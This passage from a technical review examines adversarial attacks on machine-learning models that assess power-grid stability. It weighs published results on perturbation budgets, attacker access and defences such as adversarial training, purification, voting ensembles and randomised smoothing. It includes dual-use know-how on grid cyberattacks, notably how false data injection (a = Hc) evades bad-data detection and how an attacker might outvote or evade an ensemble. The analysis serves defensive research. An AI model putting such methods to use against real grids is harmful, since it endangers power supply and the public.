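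One design, ROCKET, held up well against uniform scaling, which multiplies every reading by the same positive factor. ROCKET passes a time series through many random filters, and the version in this study uses the proportion of each filter's outputs that are positive. This probably explains much of its resilience. Scaling the readings scales a filter's weighted sums by the same factor, so positive sums stay positive, and the proportion barely changes unless the filter also adds a large constant. An attack that raises some readings and lowers others can change the sign of a sum, so resistance to uniform scaling is weak evidence of resistance to the gradient-based attacks described earlier.

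### Whether uniform scaling is a small change

Uniform scaling changes every reading by the same percentage, whereas the attacks in the previous section choose a direction for each reading separately. The linear example has 3,900 readings, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and the readings are all close to 1 p.u., raising every reading by 1 percent typically shifts the score by only 0.006, because most of the effects cancel. Flipping the case with a score of 0.1 would typically require a uniform change of about 16 percent, compared with 0.26 percent when the direction is chosen separately for each reading.

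Scaling is much more effective against a model that depends on the overall level of its inputs. If all the weights had the same sign, scaling the inputs up by 1 percent would shift the score by 0.39, as much as the most damaging change of that size. Aygul and colleagues report that the models that failed were those that depended on magnitude.

The threshold for a small perturbation is partly a convention. *QSTAformer* (2025), a study of short-term voltage stability, uses perturbation budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 p.u. and describes them as within the typical error of PMUs under the IEEE C37.118 standard. That description is generous, because the standard's basic limit in steady conditions is a 1 percent error, which only the smallest budget clearly meets. Scaling a voltage near 1 p.u. by more than 5 percent would exceed even the largest budget.

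Aygul and colleagues attribute the failures to "high-magnitude artificial artifacts", which suggests that the altered inputs were conspicuously large. Their attack is better described as gross data corruption than as an adversarial example in the usual sense. It is still a threat if nothing in the control centre rejects the data. Multiplying every voltage and current by the same factor keeps them consistent with linear circuit laws, so a check based only on those laws could miss the change. A simple limit on plausible voltages might catch it.

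### Further attacks on transient stability models

Kesici, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based framework for real-time transient stability prediction*, first identify the measurements to which a predictor is most vulnerable, to limit the resources an attack needs, and then look for the change that makes the predictor least accurate. They report a significant fall in performance in tests on the 39-bus system and a 127-bus system, and also propose a defence.

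*Benchmark of machine learning algorithms on transient stability prediction* (Aygul, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues, 2024) compared several algorithms and also found significantly lower accuracy under simulated cyberattacks. It examined the effects of renewable generation and changes in the grid's layout as well, both of which can make a model less accurate without any attack. To measure the attack's effect fairly, accuracy under attack must be compared with accuracy on clean data from the same altered grid.

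*Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Model in Power System Transient Stability Analysis* (2023) is closer to the standard research on image recognition. It applies the Carlini-Wagner method, which was developed for images, to a convolutional network trained on the 39-bus system. The attack was effective, so the method can also work on a model of rotor-angle stability. This result is more direct evidence about small perturbations than a test with uniform scaling.

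Zhang and colleagues' review describes another rotor-angle experiment, by Ren and Xu. For individual cases, Ren and Xu estimated a lower bound on the size of perturbation needed to flip a transient stability model's prediction. Once perturbations exceeded these bounds, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent. The model's inputs were power outputs, loads, power flows and voltages. As in Su and Zhao's tests, a real change in these quantities could make a different prediction correct.

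The review also covers an attack that raised a model's prediction of critical clearing time by nearly 50 milliseconds. The single machine in the first section has a critical clearing time of 164 milliseconds, so the same overestimate would make a 200-millisecond fault look survivable when it is not. Overestimates therefore have the same effect as false-stable verdicts, and can mislead engineers who use the prediction to decide how much margin the grid has.

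Several of these studies come from the same researchers. Aygul, Mohammadpourfard and Genc co-wrote papers from 2023, 2024 and 2026, and a single group developed both of the attacks by Liu and colleagues. Agreement between papers that share authors, and perhaps simulation methods, is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate laboratories.

Some models are harder to fool than others. Zhang and colleagues list a study of a neural network that checks whether a grid can withstand the loss of any one component and damp out small disturbances. A perturbation of 3.5 percent caused errors on only 1.3 percent of the test cases. This task differs from predicting the outcome of a severe fault, but the result is a reason not to assume that all models of grid security are as fragile as the AlexNet model.

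### Attacks that respect the grid's physical limits

*Cybersecurity Analysis of Data-Driven Power System Stability Assessment* builds physical constraints into the attack to address a common objection to such experiments, that the false measurements may be physically impossible. The altered input must reverse the model's prediction while staying within the limits on power and passing bad-data detection.

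The researchers attacked decision trees, which assign a label through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. A tree's output jumps between labels and has no useful gradient, so methods such as projected gradient descent do not apply directly. The researchers instead treated the attack as a nonlinear optimisation problem and tested it on the IEEE 68-bus system. They also examined whether changes designed to fool one model would fool another. The work extends the concern beyond deep networks to a type of model that engineers often prefer because its decisions are easy to inspect.

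Physical constraints also make it possible to identify cases that an attacker cannot flip at all. In Zhang and Yau (2023), in *CoRE*, the starting point is that an attacker on a power grid must obey constraints that have no equivalent in image recognition. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of robustness from this line of work:

RoC = (test cases that no permitted change can flip)/(all test cases)

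If RoC is 0.3, for instance, 30 percent of the test cases are safe from every attack that satisfies the constraints. Each of the other 70 percent has at least one permitted change that reverses the prediction. RoC is more informative than accuracy under a single attack, which may fail only because its search was poor. But RoC depends on the constraints. If the researchers leave out a check that the control centre performs, they will count some cases as vulnerable that are not.

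Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker is unlikely to control every sensor, because sensors are spread across many substations. *CoRE* therefore limits the attacker's capabilities.

### The steepest fall, in a voltage-stability model

The most dramatic result in Zhang and colleagues' review of stability models concerns short-term voltage stability. Ren, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability analysis, robustness verification, and mitigation strategy*, altered the voltage readings that a model receives after a fault, without noticeably changing their values. Zhang and colleagues report that the model's accuracy fell from more than 95 percent to below 10 percent in a white-box attack and below 20 percent in a black-box attack.

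A model with less than 10 percent accuracy is much worse than guesswork, and reversing all its predictions would make them right more than 90 percent of the time. The black-box figure is almost as striking because the attacker achieved it without knowing the model's weights, so keeping them secret would have offered little protection in this test.

An accuracy this low also implies that the white-box attack produced both false-stable and false-unstable verdicts, unless one class made up more than nine-tenths of the test set. If the attack only turned stable verdicts into unstable ones, the model would still label the unstable cases correctly, so its accuracy could fall below 10 percent only if more than 90 percent of the test cases were stable. The same reasoning applies to an attack that only turned unstable verdicts into stable ones. Liu and colleagues' attack, by contrast, produced errors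 in only one direction.

Readers comparing such results have to be careful with the terms "false positive" and "false negative". Song and colleagues count instability as the positive class, so a false negative is a missed instability. Liu and colleagues code stability as 1 and instability as 0, so a reader who takes 1 as the positive class would call a missed instability a false positive.

Ren and colleagues studied voltage recovery, so their result does not show that transient stability models are equally vulnerable. However, the two kinds of model can use very similar inputs. Liu and colleagues also used post-fault bus voltages, but to predict loss of synchronism. A gradient-based attack could therefore plausibly do comparable damage to a rotor-angle model, though how much would depend on how clearly the voltages separate stable from unstable cases.

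Zhang and colleagues criticise the voltage study for treating measurements too much like image pixels. Ren and colleagues showed that small changes can make the model give wrong answers, but a control centre might have rejected some of the altered readings. Four of the six researchers on that paper, including Song, later worked on Song and colleagues' study of how realistic such attacks are.

### From wrong labels to damage on a grid

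In most of the experiments, researchers train a model on simulated faults, alter its inputs, and count how many of its predictions become wrong. This is a sound way to look for weaknesses in a model, but the warnings about blackouts depend on several further steps that the reported results do not measure.

The effect of a fooled model's prediction on the grid is unknown. The warnings involve different actions. Zhang and colleagues refer to preventive control before a fault, Song and colleagues to fault isolation, and *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids* to load shedding and backup systems. To test any of these claims, researchers would have to connect the model to a simulated control system, alter the measurements, and continue the simulation until the grid either recovered or collapsed.

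The closest example in Zhang and colleagues' review is a model that chooses how much load to shed when voltages are low. A white-box attack reduced its performance by more than 30 percent. Because the model controls the response directly, this result is more informative about consequences than a count of wrong labels. But it concerns voltage control, and a lower performance score does not necessarily mean a blackout.

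Liu and colleagues also do not report how close each fault's duration was to its critical clearing time, so readers cannot tell how near the flipped cases were to the grid's stability boundary. The faults last between 0.10 and 0.35 seconds, a range that could include cases both near that boundary and far from it. The flips could therefore reflect either a lack of information in the data or a badly placed decision boundary.

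Accuracy under attack is also not the probability of a blackout. For an attack that relies on hiding an instability, the probability is roughly the product of three terms:

P(unstable fault during the attack) × P(false-stable verdict during such a fault) × P(blackout after that verdict)

The experiments concern the chance that the model misses an unstable fault. Suppose an attack raises that chance to 90 percent, but the attacker has only a 1 percent chance of being active during an unstable fault, and other protection prevents a blackout in half of those cases. The overall probability is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. The 1 percent figure would be much higher for an attacker who can wait for a severe fault or cause one, and the 0.5 would be higher for a grid that relies entirely on the model.

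## The case that such attacks ask too much of an attacker

In attack experiments, the attacker usually has the measurements and the model from the start. Zhang and colleagues found that most studies of machine learning on power grids assume an attacker who knows everything about the grid and the model's inputs, and that very few assume one with limited capabilities.

In 2021, Song, Tan and colleagues objected to this habit in *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*. They compare grids with lane detection in cars, which researchers have misled with stickers on the road. An attacker can study the road beforehand and take time to design the sticker, but cannot see a grid's post-fault voltages before the fault happens. Song and colleagues do not dismiss the danger, but they warn that transferring every worry from computer vision to power grids "without discrimination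 may hinder innovations". They extended the work in a journal article, published online in October 2022 and in print in March 2024. Both versions test short-term voltage stability, not rotor-angle stability.

### Four kinds of access

Song and colleagues list four things that an attack might require: the ability to see the true voltages as they arrive (read access), the ability to change them (write access), the model's design and weights, and the data that its developers trained it on.

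Song and colleagues do not treat the four as equally hard to get. The model and its training data stay the same from day to day, so an intruder could take them months in advance, for instance by deceiving an employee. Someone with only a working copy of the program could feed it many inputs, record its outputs and train a substitute. They therefore give little weight to secrecy as a defence. *QSTAformer*, by contrast, leaves black-box attacks out of its tests because they need many queries, which a grid operator could easily notice. This is a good argument about queries to a live system, but queries to a stolen copy would leave no trace in the control centre.

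Read and write access are harder because the attacker needs them live, in the second after a fault. An attacker who tailors the disturbance to one event cannot start calculating it until the whole voltage trace has arrived, and must replace the readings before the model receives them. The calculation can be quick, since Liu and colleagues' attack on a transient stability model generated each disturbance in under a millisecond. But the attacker must hold back every reading until the last one arrives, and in a one-second window the first reading is by then a second old. PMU readings carry time stamps, so a control centre that monitors delays might notice.

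### What limited access does to the attacks

To measure how much access each method needs, Song and colleagues simulated 6,536 three-phase faults on the IEEE 39-bus system, with small and large motors among the loads. The faults lasted 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and ended when breakers tripped one or two lines. The team trained a convolutional network on 4,536 of the cases and used 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The network labelled 99.5 percent of the validation cases correctly.

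Random changes of up to 0.2 p.u. in the readings left the model 99.3 percent accurate on the test cases, only 0.2 points lower than on clean data. The researchers drew each change from a standard normal distribution and capped it at 0.2 p.u. in either direction, so about 84 percent of the readings moved by the full 0.2. The fast gradient sign method, with the same limit, reduced accuracy to 45.4 percent. The two sets of changes were almost equal in size, so nearly all the damage came from choosing the direction of each change.

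That attack altered the inputs from every bus. The researchers then restricted each method to a subset of buses and also tried changes computed on a substitute model. The table gives the neural network's accuracy under attack.

| Method | Computed on the target model | Computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 84.2% with 15 buses, 45.5% with 20 | 95.7% with 15 buses, 56.7% with 20 |
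| Projected gradient descent | 95.4% with 15 buses, 57.6% with 20 | 63.3% with 30 buses, 46.1% with 35 |
| DeepFool | 15.2% with 30 buses, 8.0% with 35 | Still 84.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15.5% with all 39, little effect with fewer | Still 99.6% |
| Universal, from accumulated DeepFool changes | 99.2% with 20 buses, 50.0% with 25 | Similar |
| Universal, from a generating network | 99.2% with 15 buses, 62.8% with 20 | Similar |

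When altering 15 buses or fewer, no method computed on the target model brought accuracy below 84 percent. Several methods worked well with 20 or 25 buses, and Song and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, an attacker must alter about half the buses.

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the two most damaging methods, also need the most access. DeepFool worked well with access to at least 30 of the 39 buses, and Carlini-Wagner only with access to all 39. Both lost most of their effect when computed on a substitute model. Song and colleagues explain that the changes these methods make fit the substitute too closely to transfer. The other four methods did transfer, though the target had the same design and training data as the substitute.

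### Whether an attacker really needs half the buses

The figure of one half depends on which buses the researchers altered. They altered the first 1, 5, 10 and so on, in numerical order. Elsewhere they describe the choice as one random combination, and note that there are more than 635 million ways to choose 10 buses out of 39. Either way, they did not look for the most sensitive buses, which a capable attacker would do.

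The linear example from earlier in the report shows how much this could matter. The largest possible shift in the score is the budget multiplied by the total size of the weights on the altered readings:

shift = ε × Σ|wi|

If every bus carries the same weight, disturbing 20 of the 39 buses gives 51 percent of the maximum shift. If five buses carry half the total weight, disturbing those five gives 50 percent. A neural network is not linear, but its predictions may also depend much more on some buses than on others. The rule of thumb is therefore closer to an upper estimate than to a minimum for this network and budget. Liu and colleagues' attack disturbed only three of 39 buses, which also suggests that fewer may be enough, although it used a different model and produced only false alarms.

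Altering buses in numerical order creates a further problem on this test grid. The ten generators connect at buses 30 to 39, so none of the tests with 25 buses or fewer altered the voltage at a generator. A model of rotor-angle stability might rely heavily on those voltages. The figure of one half might not carry over to such a model, but the need for live readings would, because it follows from how the tailored attacks work.

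The fewer buses an attacker alters, the larger the change at each one must be. In the linear model with equal weights, altering 20 buses by 0.2 p.u. has about the same effect as altering all 39 by 0.1 p.u. If the changes must be smaller than that, the attack fails unless the attacker chooses buses that affect the output more.

### How small 0.2 per unit is

The IEEE C37.118 standard judges a PMU by its total vector error, which compares the reported voltage V̂ with the true voltage V, taking magnitude and angle together:

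TVE = |V̂ − V| / |V|

The standard limits the error to 1 percent in steady conditions and 3 percent when the signal oscillates. After a sudden step, it limits how long the error may stay above 1 percent. For a voltage of 1 p.u., a false change of 0.2 p.u. in magnitude is an error of 20 percent, or twenty times the steady limit. At 0.7 p.u., the same change is an error of 29 percent. The largest budget in *QSTAformer* is only 0.05 p.u., a quarter of that change.

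Song and colleagues also tried smaller budgets with projected gradient descent. They describe budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 p.u., but not 0.01 p.u., as effective once the attacker controls enough buses. Only the 0.01 p.u. budget is within the steady PMU limit. This suggests that their network is not fragile to perturbations the size of ordinary sensor error, at least when the attacker uses projected gradient descent.

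The network's input begins only after the fault has cleared, so the 0.2 p.u. budget should be compared with how far the voltages recover. It would be modest next to the swing during the short circuit itself, when voltages near the fault fall almost to zero. Song and colleagues describe a voltage as recovered when it is less than 10 percent from its nominal value, and the budget is twice that margin. *QSTAformer* treats voltages that stay above 0.9 p.u. as clearly stable and a persistent drop below 0.7 p.u. as clearly unstable. The gap between those thresholds equals the budget, and 1,150 of the paper's 2,040 simulated cases fell into neither group.

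An attacker with that budget could therefore make a voltage stuck at 0.7 p.u. read 0.9 p.u. An experienced engineer might also judge the altered trace stable. With a budget this large, some stable and unstable cases may be too close together for any model to tell apart under attack. However, Song and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by retraining, which suggests that most of their cases were not that close.

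The altered traces can also be jagged, since successive readings may move in opposite directions. Song and colleagues mention that an attacker could add a smoothness condition, but did not impose one. Such a condition would greatly restrict the attacker. In the linear example with weights of random sign, if the readings at each bus must shift by a constant amount for the whole second, the positive and negative weights at that bus largely cancel, and the best attack lowers the score by only about 0.03 instead of 0.39. Looser smoothness conditions would allow a reduction between these two figures.

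### The size of the DeepFool changes

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools the model, so its results come closest to showing how much an attacker must alter. With 25 buses or fewer, Song and colleagues report an average change of 0.27 to 2.12 p.u. per bus, which they call unreasonably large, since a normal voltage is about 1 p.u. With 30 or more buses, the average is at most 0.16 p.u.

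The conference paper defines these figures as a per-bus average of the L2 size. Each bus contributes 100 readings. If the sum runs over all 100, a change of 0.027 p.u. in every reading has an L2 size of

√(100 × 0.027²) = 0.27 p.u.

The typical change to a reading would then be a tenth of the reported figure, or 0.027 to 0.212 p.u. with 25 buses or fewer and at most 0.016 p.u. with 30 or more. Since 0.016 p.u. is not far above the 1 percent PMU limit, the claim that the changes are unreasonably large would hold only for attacks on very few buses.

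The definition also affects the comparison between methods. Song and colleagues chose the 0.2 p.u. budget partly because it was close to DeepFool's 0.16, to make the comparison fair. But a change of 0.2 p.u. in all 100 readings of a bus has an L2 size of 2.0 p.u. If 0.16 is an L2 size over those readings, the fast gradient sign method's budget allowed changes more than ten times as large as DeepFool's. If 0.16 is instead an average per reading, the original comparison holds. The published description fits the L2 interpretation better, but Song and colleagues' comparison of the figures with nominal voltage fits the per-reading average.

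### What an accuracy of 50 percent could mean

Several of the attacks reduce accuracy only to roughly 50 percent. A network that always gave the same output would also score 50 percent if half the test cases were stable. Such a network would raise constant false alarms if that output were "unstable", but would miss every voltage collapse if it were "stable".

The universal attacks plausibly make the classifier give every case the same label. Adding the same change to every case tends to push all the scores in one direction, as in the linear example. The results also level off, as they would if every case got the same label, because a larger attack could not then lower accuracy any further. Accuracy under the accumulated DeepFool change falls from 99.2 to 50.0 percent between 20 and 25 buses, and the generating network does little further damage beyond 20.

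The fast gradient sign method did not make the model give the same answer for every case. Song and colleagues show one unstable case that the attack caused the model to classify as stable and, in the conference paper, one stable case that it caused the model to classify as unstable. The accuracy figures also suggest this. If the model's 50.0 percent accuracy under the universal attack came from a constant answer, then the 1,000 test cases, which both attacks used, were evenly divided between stable and unstable. Either constant answer would score exactly 50 percent on such a set, so the model's 45.4 percent accuracy under the fast gradient sign method could not come from one.

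Identifying the constant answer would require the number of stable and unstable test cases and the errors in each group, but Song and colleagues give only overall accuracy. Their results on clean data are an ambiguous clue. On the 1,000 validation cases, the network was 99.5 percent accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0 percent and a false-negative rate of 0.5 percent, so all five errors were missed instabilities. A false-negative rate normally means the share of unstable cases that a model misses, and five misses can be 0.5 percent only if more than 900 of the 1,000 cases were unstable. With a similar test set, 50 percent accuracy would mean at least 400 missed instabilities, and neither constant answer could produce that accuracy. If the researchers instead meant 0.5 percent of all cases, the classes could be evenly divided and the constant answer could be either one.

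DeepFool reduces accuracy to 8.0 percent, which on a test set divided evenly between stable and unstable cases requires both missed instabilities and false alarms. Song and colleagues consider the universal attacks the most realistic, but it is unclear whether those attacks would create a blackout risk or a series of false alarms.

### Universal perturbations and false data injection

Universal perturbations need no live readings, so Song and colleagues rate them as more credible than tailored attacks. They consider these perturbations as credible as classic false data injection, an attack on state estimation, the calculation that infers a grid's state from its measurements.

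In its simplest form, state estimation assumes that the measurements z depend on the state x through a fixed matrix H, plus an error e:

z = Hx + e

Bad-data detection checks how well the measurements fit some possible state. Suppose an attacker picks any vector c and adds a = Hc to the measurements. They become

z + a = H(x + c) + e

The false measurements fit the false state x + c as well as the true ones fitted x, so they pass the check. The attacker has to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and lines, but does not need to know the current measurements. Song and colleagues base their comparison on the fact that both attacks rely on fixed knowledge that an intruder can collect beforehand.

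The comparison is sound for read access but weaker elsewhere. The algebra guarantees that classic false data injection passes the bad-data check, at least in the linear model. A universal perturbation has no such guarantee, and Song and colleagues did not test theirs against any check of that kind. The two attacks also differ in timing. State estimation runs continuously, so a false injection can work at almost any moment. The universal perturbation in these tests has a separate value for each of 3,900 readings, starting when the fault clears. An attacker would have to recognise that moment and align the pattern with it, or find a pattern that still works when it is slightly early or late. The four access requirements do not include timing, although Zhang and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

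False data injection is also a debatable standard of comparison. Song and colleagues treat it as credible largely because it has worried researchers for years, which doesn't show that anyone could carry it out on a particular grid. However, its requirements have fallen over time. According to Zhang and colleagues, early versions assumed complete knowledge of the grid's layout and lines. Later versions needed that information only for the region under attack, and some now infer what they need from measurements alone, though these are only nearly undetectable. The requirements for attacks on learned assessors could fall in the same way, so it is risky to rely on them being too demanding.

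### An intruder with simpler options

An attacker needs access to the data to alter dozens of voltage traces. Song and colleagues consider access through the control centre's network, the communication links to it, and the sensors. An attacker on the links would have to intercept the data and defeat encryption. An attacker at a sensor would need unusual skill and could not tailor the attack, because they could not see the rest of the grid in time. Song and colleagues still think that neither the links nor the sensors can be ignored.

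An intruder inside the control centre could alter the data from every bus, but Song and colleagues consider such an attacker "ill-motivated" to use adversarial examples, because someone with that much control could simply change the model's output. The best-known attack on a grid, in Ukraine, fits this argument. Zhang and colleagues recount that the intruders first got in through a phishing email and could eventually open circuit breakers at substations. They did not need to fool a model, which suggests that intruders who get that far will choose the most direct way to cut off power.

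One reply is that intruders usually gain only partial access. An intruder may reach the measurements but not the software that assesses them, particularly if the operator keeps the two on separate networks. Such an intruder cannot change the assessment result directly. Zhang and colleagues cite failure scenarios from NESCOR, a US programme on cybersecurity in the electricity sector, in which attackers corrupt measurements on the links between substations.

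An attacker might also alter the measurements, rather than overwrite the model's verdict, to hide the attack. Engineers can detect an overwritten verdict by running the model again on the stored measurements and comparing the results. But if the attacker alters the measurements before the control centre stores them, a second run gives the same wrong answer, and engineers may mistake the attack for an ordinary model error. The attack would be easier to detect if the substations kept their own records, or if the altered traces were as jagged as the ones in these tests.

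Zhang and colleagues also defend worst-case tests, which give the attacker every advantage. They accept that full knowledge of a model may be unrealistic, but argue that these tests show developers what they must protect against. A model that withstands every change the test permits also withstands attackers who can make only some of those changes. If a model fails, it has a weakness, but how urgently an operator should act on it depends on what an attacker could actually reach on that grid.

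## The case that training and certification can fix the weakness

Other researchers treat the fragility of learned assessors as an engineering fault. In their view, developers can measure how far each case is from being misclassified, retrain the model to increase that distance, and sometimes prove that no change below a given size will alter the label. Several studies report accuracy of about 95 percent or more under attack after retraining. The significance of these figures depends largely on whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence, since an attacker who knows about it can design a change to get around it.

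### Measuring the distance to a wrong verdict

Ren and colleagues, whose voltage-stability model lost most of its accuracy under attack, proposed an index of robustness. In its simplest form, it is the average over N test cases of the smallest change that flips the model's label:

ρ = (1/N) Σ ‖ηmin(xi)‖

A higher ρ means that an attacker must, on average, alter the measurements more. The method estimates each distance from a linear approximation of the model, much as DeepFool does. Su and Zhao point out that a smaller change may be enough, because the real decision boundary is not flat. The index can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. An average can also hide cases that are easy to flip. If half the cases need a change of 0.30 and the other half only 0.02, ρ is 0.16.

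Another approach bounds how fast the model's score can change. If the score is a distance s from the threshold and can change by at most L per unit of change in the input, then no input change smaller than s/L can flip the label. This limit is exact for a linear model, but L is hard to find for a neural network. Su and Zhao report that Ren and Xu estimate L by sampling points around each case. Sampling can miss the point where the score changes fastest, which would make the estimate of L too small and the calculated safe distance too large.

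### Training on altered measurements

The most common remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered cases with their correct labels to the training data. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard for image networks, training solves two problems at once:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ maximum of J(θ, x + η, y) over ‖η‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the most damaging change within the budget. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered cases. The attack has to run again as the weights change, because a change that causes errors in an early version of the network may not cause them in a later one.

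Ren and colleagues report that adversarial training was effective for their voltage-stability model in both white-box and black-box tests. The hardest test of a retrained model is a white-box attack computed on the retrained network. Changes computed on the original network may resemble those in the retraining data, in which case the test shows only that the model resists attacks like those it was trained on.

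Song and colleagues added 1,000 altered cases, with a budget of 0.2 p.u., to the 4,536 in their training set. They retrained one model on cases altered by the fast gradient sign method and another on cases altered by projected gradient descent, then ran new attacks against both. They also tested input cleansing, in which a separate network is meant to restore the original readings before the assessor uses them. The table shows which defences kept accuracy above 80 percent in their tests on short-term voltage stability.

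| Attack | Trained on fast gradient sign | Trained on projected gradient descent | Input cleansing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Yes | Yes | Only if computed on the target |
| Projected gradient descent | Only if computed on a substitute | Yes | Only if computed on the target |
| DeepFool | No | No | No |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universal, accumulated DeepFool | Yes | Yes | No |
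| Universal, generating network | Only if computed on a substitute | Yes | No |

Training on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent stopped both universal perturbations, which Song and colleagues consider the most credible attacks. Accuracy on unaltered test cases fell only slightly, from 99.5 to 98.6 percent. But DeepFool attacks computed on the hardened model reduced accuracy to as little as 1.4 percent.

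That figure is weaker evidence against retraining than it seems, because DeepFool has no limit on the size of its changes and can defeat almost any model that gives more than one answer. If retraining doubled the distance from every case to the decision boundary, an attacker would have to alter the readings twice as much, but accuracy under DeepFool could still be close to zero. A fairer test would compare the average size of DeepFool's changes before and after retraining, which Ren and colleagues' index measures. Song and colleagues also added their altered cases in a single batch, whereas the standard method keeps generating new ones, so their result does not show the most that adversarial training can achieve.

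### Cleaning the readings

Input cleansing did worse than retraining. The cleansing network was trained on 1,000 perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method against the target model, and it did poorly against perturbations computed on a substitute model. When the accumulated DeepFool perturbation covered 20 buses, it got past the network in 49.5 percent of cases. Placing the cleansing network in front of a retrained model made the retrained model less accurate under some universal attacks. These results are a best case for the defence, because no attacker in the tests tried to defeat the cleansing itself. Song and colleagues left that out because they regarded it as an open research problem.

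Later work on purification follows the same idea with different tools. Zhao, Yue and Wang of Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed purifying measurements online for stability assessment in a 2023 paper, announced in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory Describe Findings in Machine Learning* (2024). *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model adds random noise to the readings, which masks the attacker's pattern, and then removes the noise to recover a plausible signal. The classifier in this study identifies events in PMU data and does not assess stability, but the inputs are similar.

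Purification's practical advantage is that engineers don't have to retrain the assessor. But the noise it adds must be strong enough to mask the attack and weak enough to preserve the difference between a stable and an unstable case, which is tiny near the stability boundary. An attacker with a copy of the purifier can also treat it and the assessor as one large model and search for changes that survive purification, so a convincing test has to include that attack.

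Kesici and colleagues defend a model of transient stability, not only voltage stability, with unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without labels. One of their tools, principal component analysis, finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal measurements. A set of readings that does not fit those patterns is suspicious. This should work well against careless tampering, but an attacker who knows the patterns could make only changes that combine them, much as classic false data injection makes only changes that the grid model allows.

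### Flagging uncertain inputs

Since neither retraining nor cleansing stopped DeepFool, Song and colleagues proposed a group of networks that vote. If the networks agree, the majority gives the verdict. If they disagree too much, the system treats the input as a possible attack and passes it to a human expert. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the votes,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

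where p is the share of networks that vote "unstable". It is zero when all agree and reaches 0.69 when they are evenly split.

Song and colleagues recommend a group of 39 small networks, one for each bus, which takes less than a millisecond to run. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of each network's connections, adds variety. With a false-alarm rate below 8 percent on clean data, the group flagged 73.8 percent of the altered cases and correctly classified the other 26.2 percent, so no attack succeeded. A group of 40 full-size networks, each using data from all the buses, flagged 99.2 percent, but 0.3 percent of the attacks succeeded.

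Song and colleagues compare the voting group's perfect score with the retrained model's 1.4 percent accuracy, but the voting group faced an easier test. The attacker had full access to the retrained model, but attacked the voting group with changes computed on a substitute network and without knowing about the vote. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner lose most of their effect when computed on a substitute, even against an undefended network. An attacker who knew about the vote could add up the losses of all 39 networks and look for a change that fools most of them at once.

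The one-network-per-bus design has an advantage however much the attacker knows, because altering the readings at one bus affects only one vote. If all 39 networks correctly vote "unstable", an attacker who controls 19 buses is still outvoted 20 to 19. Changing the result without being flagged is even harder. With a threshold of H = 0.5, for example, at most seven networks can disagree with the rest, so the attacker must change at least 32 votes. However, networks that each see only one bus may disagree more often about difficult cases, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

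Triggering the flag is much easier than avoiding it. In the same example, changing eight votes is enough to trigger it. The system then gives no false verdict, but no usable one either. Before a fault, an expert could run a full simulation of the flagged case. In the second after a fault, nobody has time to review it, so engineers would have to decide in advance how the controls should respond.

### Recent defences for voltage stability

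Two studies from 2025 report high accuracy on the IEEE 39-bus system with more elaborate networks. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, combine a recurrent network, which follows each signal over time, with a graph attention network, which learns how strongly connected buses affect one another. They trained and tested the model on perturbations of strength 0.04 on normalised inputs, generated by the fast gradient sign method, together with denial-of-service attacks that block some of the data. The model was 96.66 percent accurate under white-box attack and 94.13 percent under black-box attack, compared with 95.38 and 92.58 percent for a Transformer and 87.18 and 83.18 percent for a decision tree.

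White-box attacks did less damage than black-box ones to every model in the comparison. This is odd, because an attacker with full access to a model can also use any black-box method. Li and colleagues explain that training on white-box examples prepares a model better. That makes sense if the figures compare training data, but then they do not measure what an attacker with full access to the finished model could do. The decision tree supports this reading, because it has no gradient from which to compute such an attack, so its altered test cases must have come from another source.

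The model was also surprisingly sensitive to ordinary noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, where the noise is about 1 percent of the signal, accuracy fell from 99.32 to 92.49 percent, and at 30 decibels to 85.28 percent. Random noise normally does far less harm than an adversarial change of similar size. The noise and adversarial tests use different scales, so comparing them directly is risky. But if Li and colleagues used the same hardened model for both, it may have adapted to one particular attack without becoming less sensitive to small changes in general.

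*QSTAformer* replaces part of a Transformer with a simulated quantum circuit. After adversarial training, its accuracy averaged 95.43 percent under three attacks, compared with 99.91 percent on clean data. The attacks were an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and Carlini-Wagner. The researchers mixed altered and clean cases before splitting them into training and test sets. The test attacks therefore came from the same batch as the training attacks and were generated before the model was hardened.

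Most of the improvement seems to come from preparing the data rather than from the quantum circuit. Without data preparation, the same network was 63.89 percent accurate on clean cases and 54.17 percent under attack. Relabelling ambiguous cases by clustering raised accuracy under attack to 73.17 percent, adding synthetic cases raised it to 82.25 percent, and doing both raised it to 95.43 percent. Clustering makes the task easier by giving similar cases the same label, but its labels for borderline cases may not match what the grid would do. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Power System Stability Assessment* (Yu and Zhou, 2024) applies a related approach to transient stability.

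### Smoothing with random noise

A model that resists the attacks in these tests may still fail against a better one. Certification removes this limitation by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. Randomised smoothing does this for almost any model. It adds Gaussian noise to the readings x many times, classifies each noisy copy, and gives the most common label. Su and Zhao report that Ren and Xu applied the method to stability assessors in 2023.

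The proof relies on the fact that a small shift in the readings moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a share pA of the copies gets the winning label. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. If an attacker shifts the readings by a Euclidean (L2) distance r, the winning label's share cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

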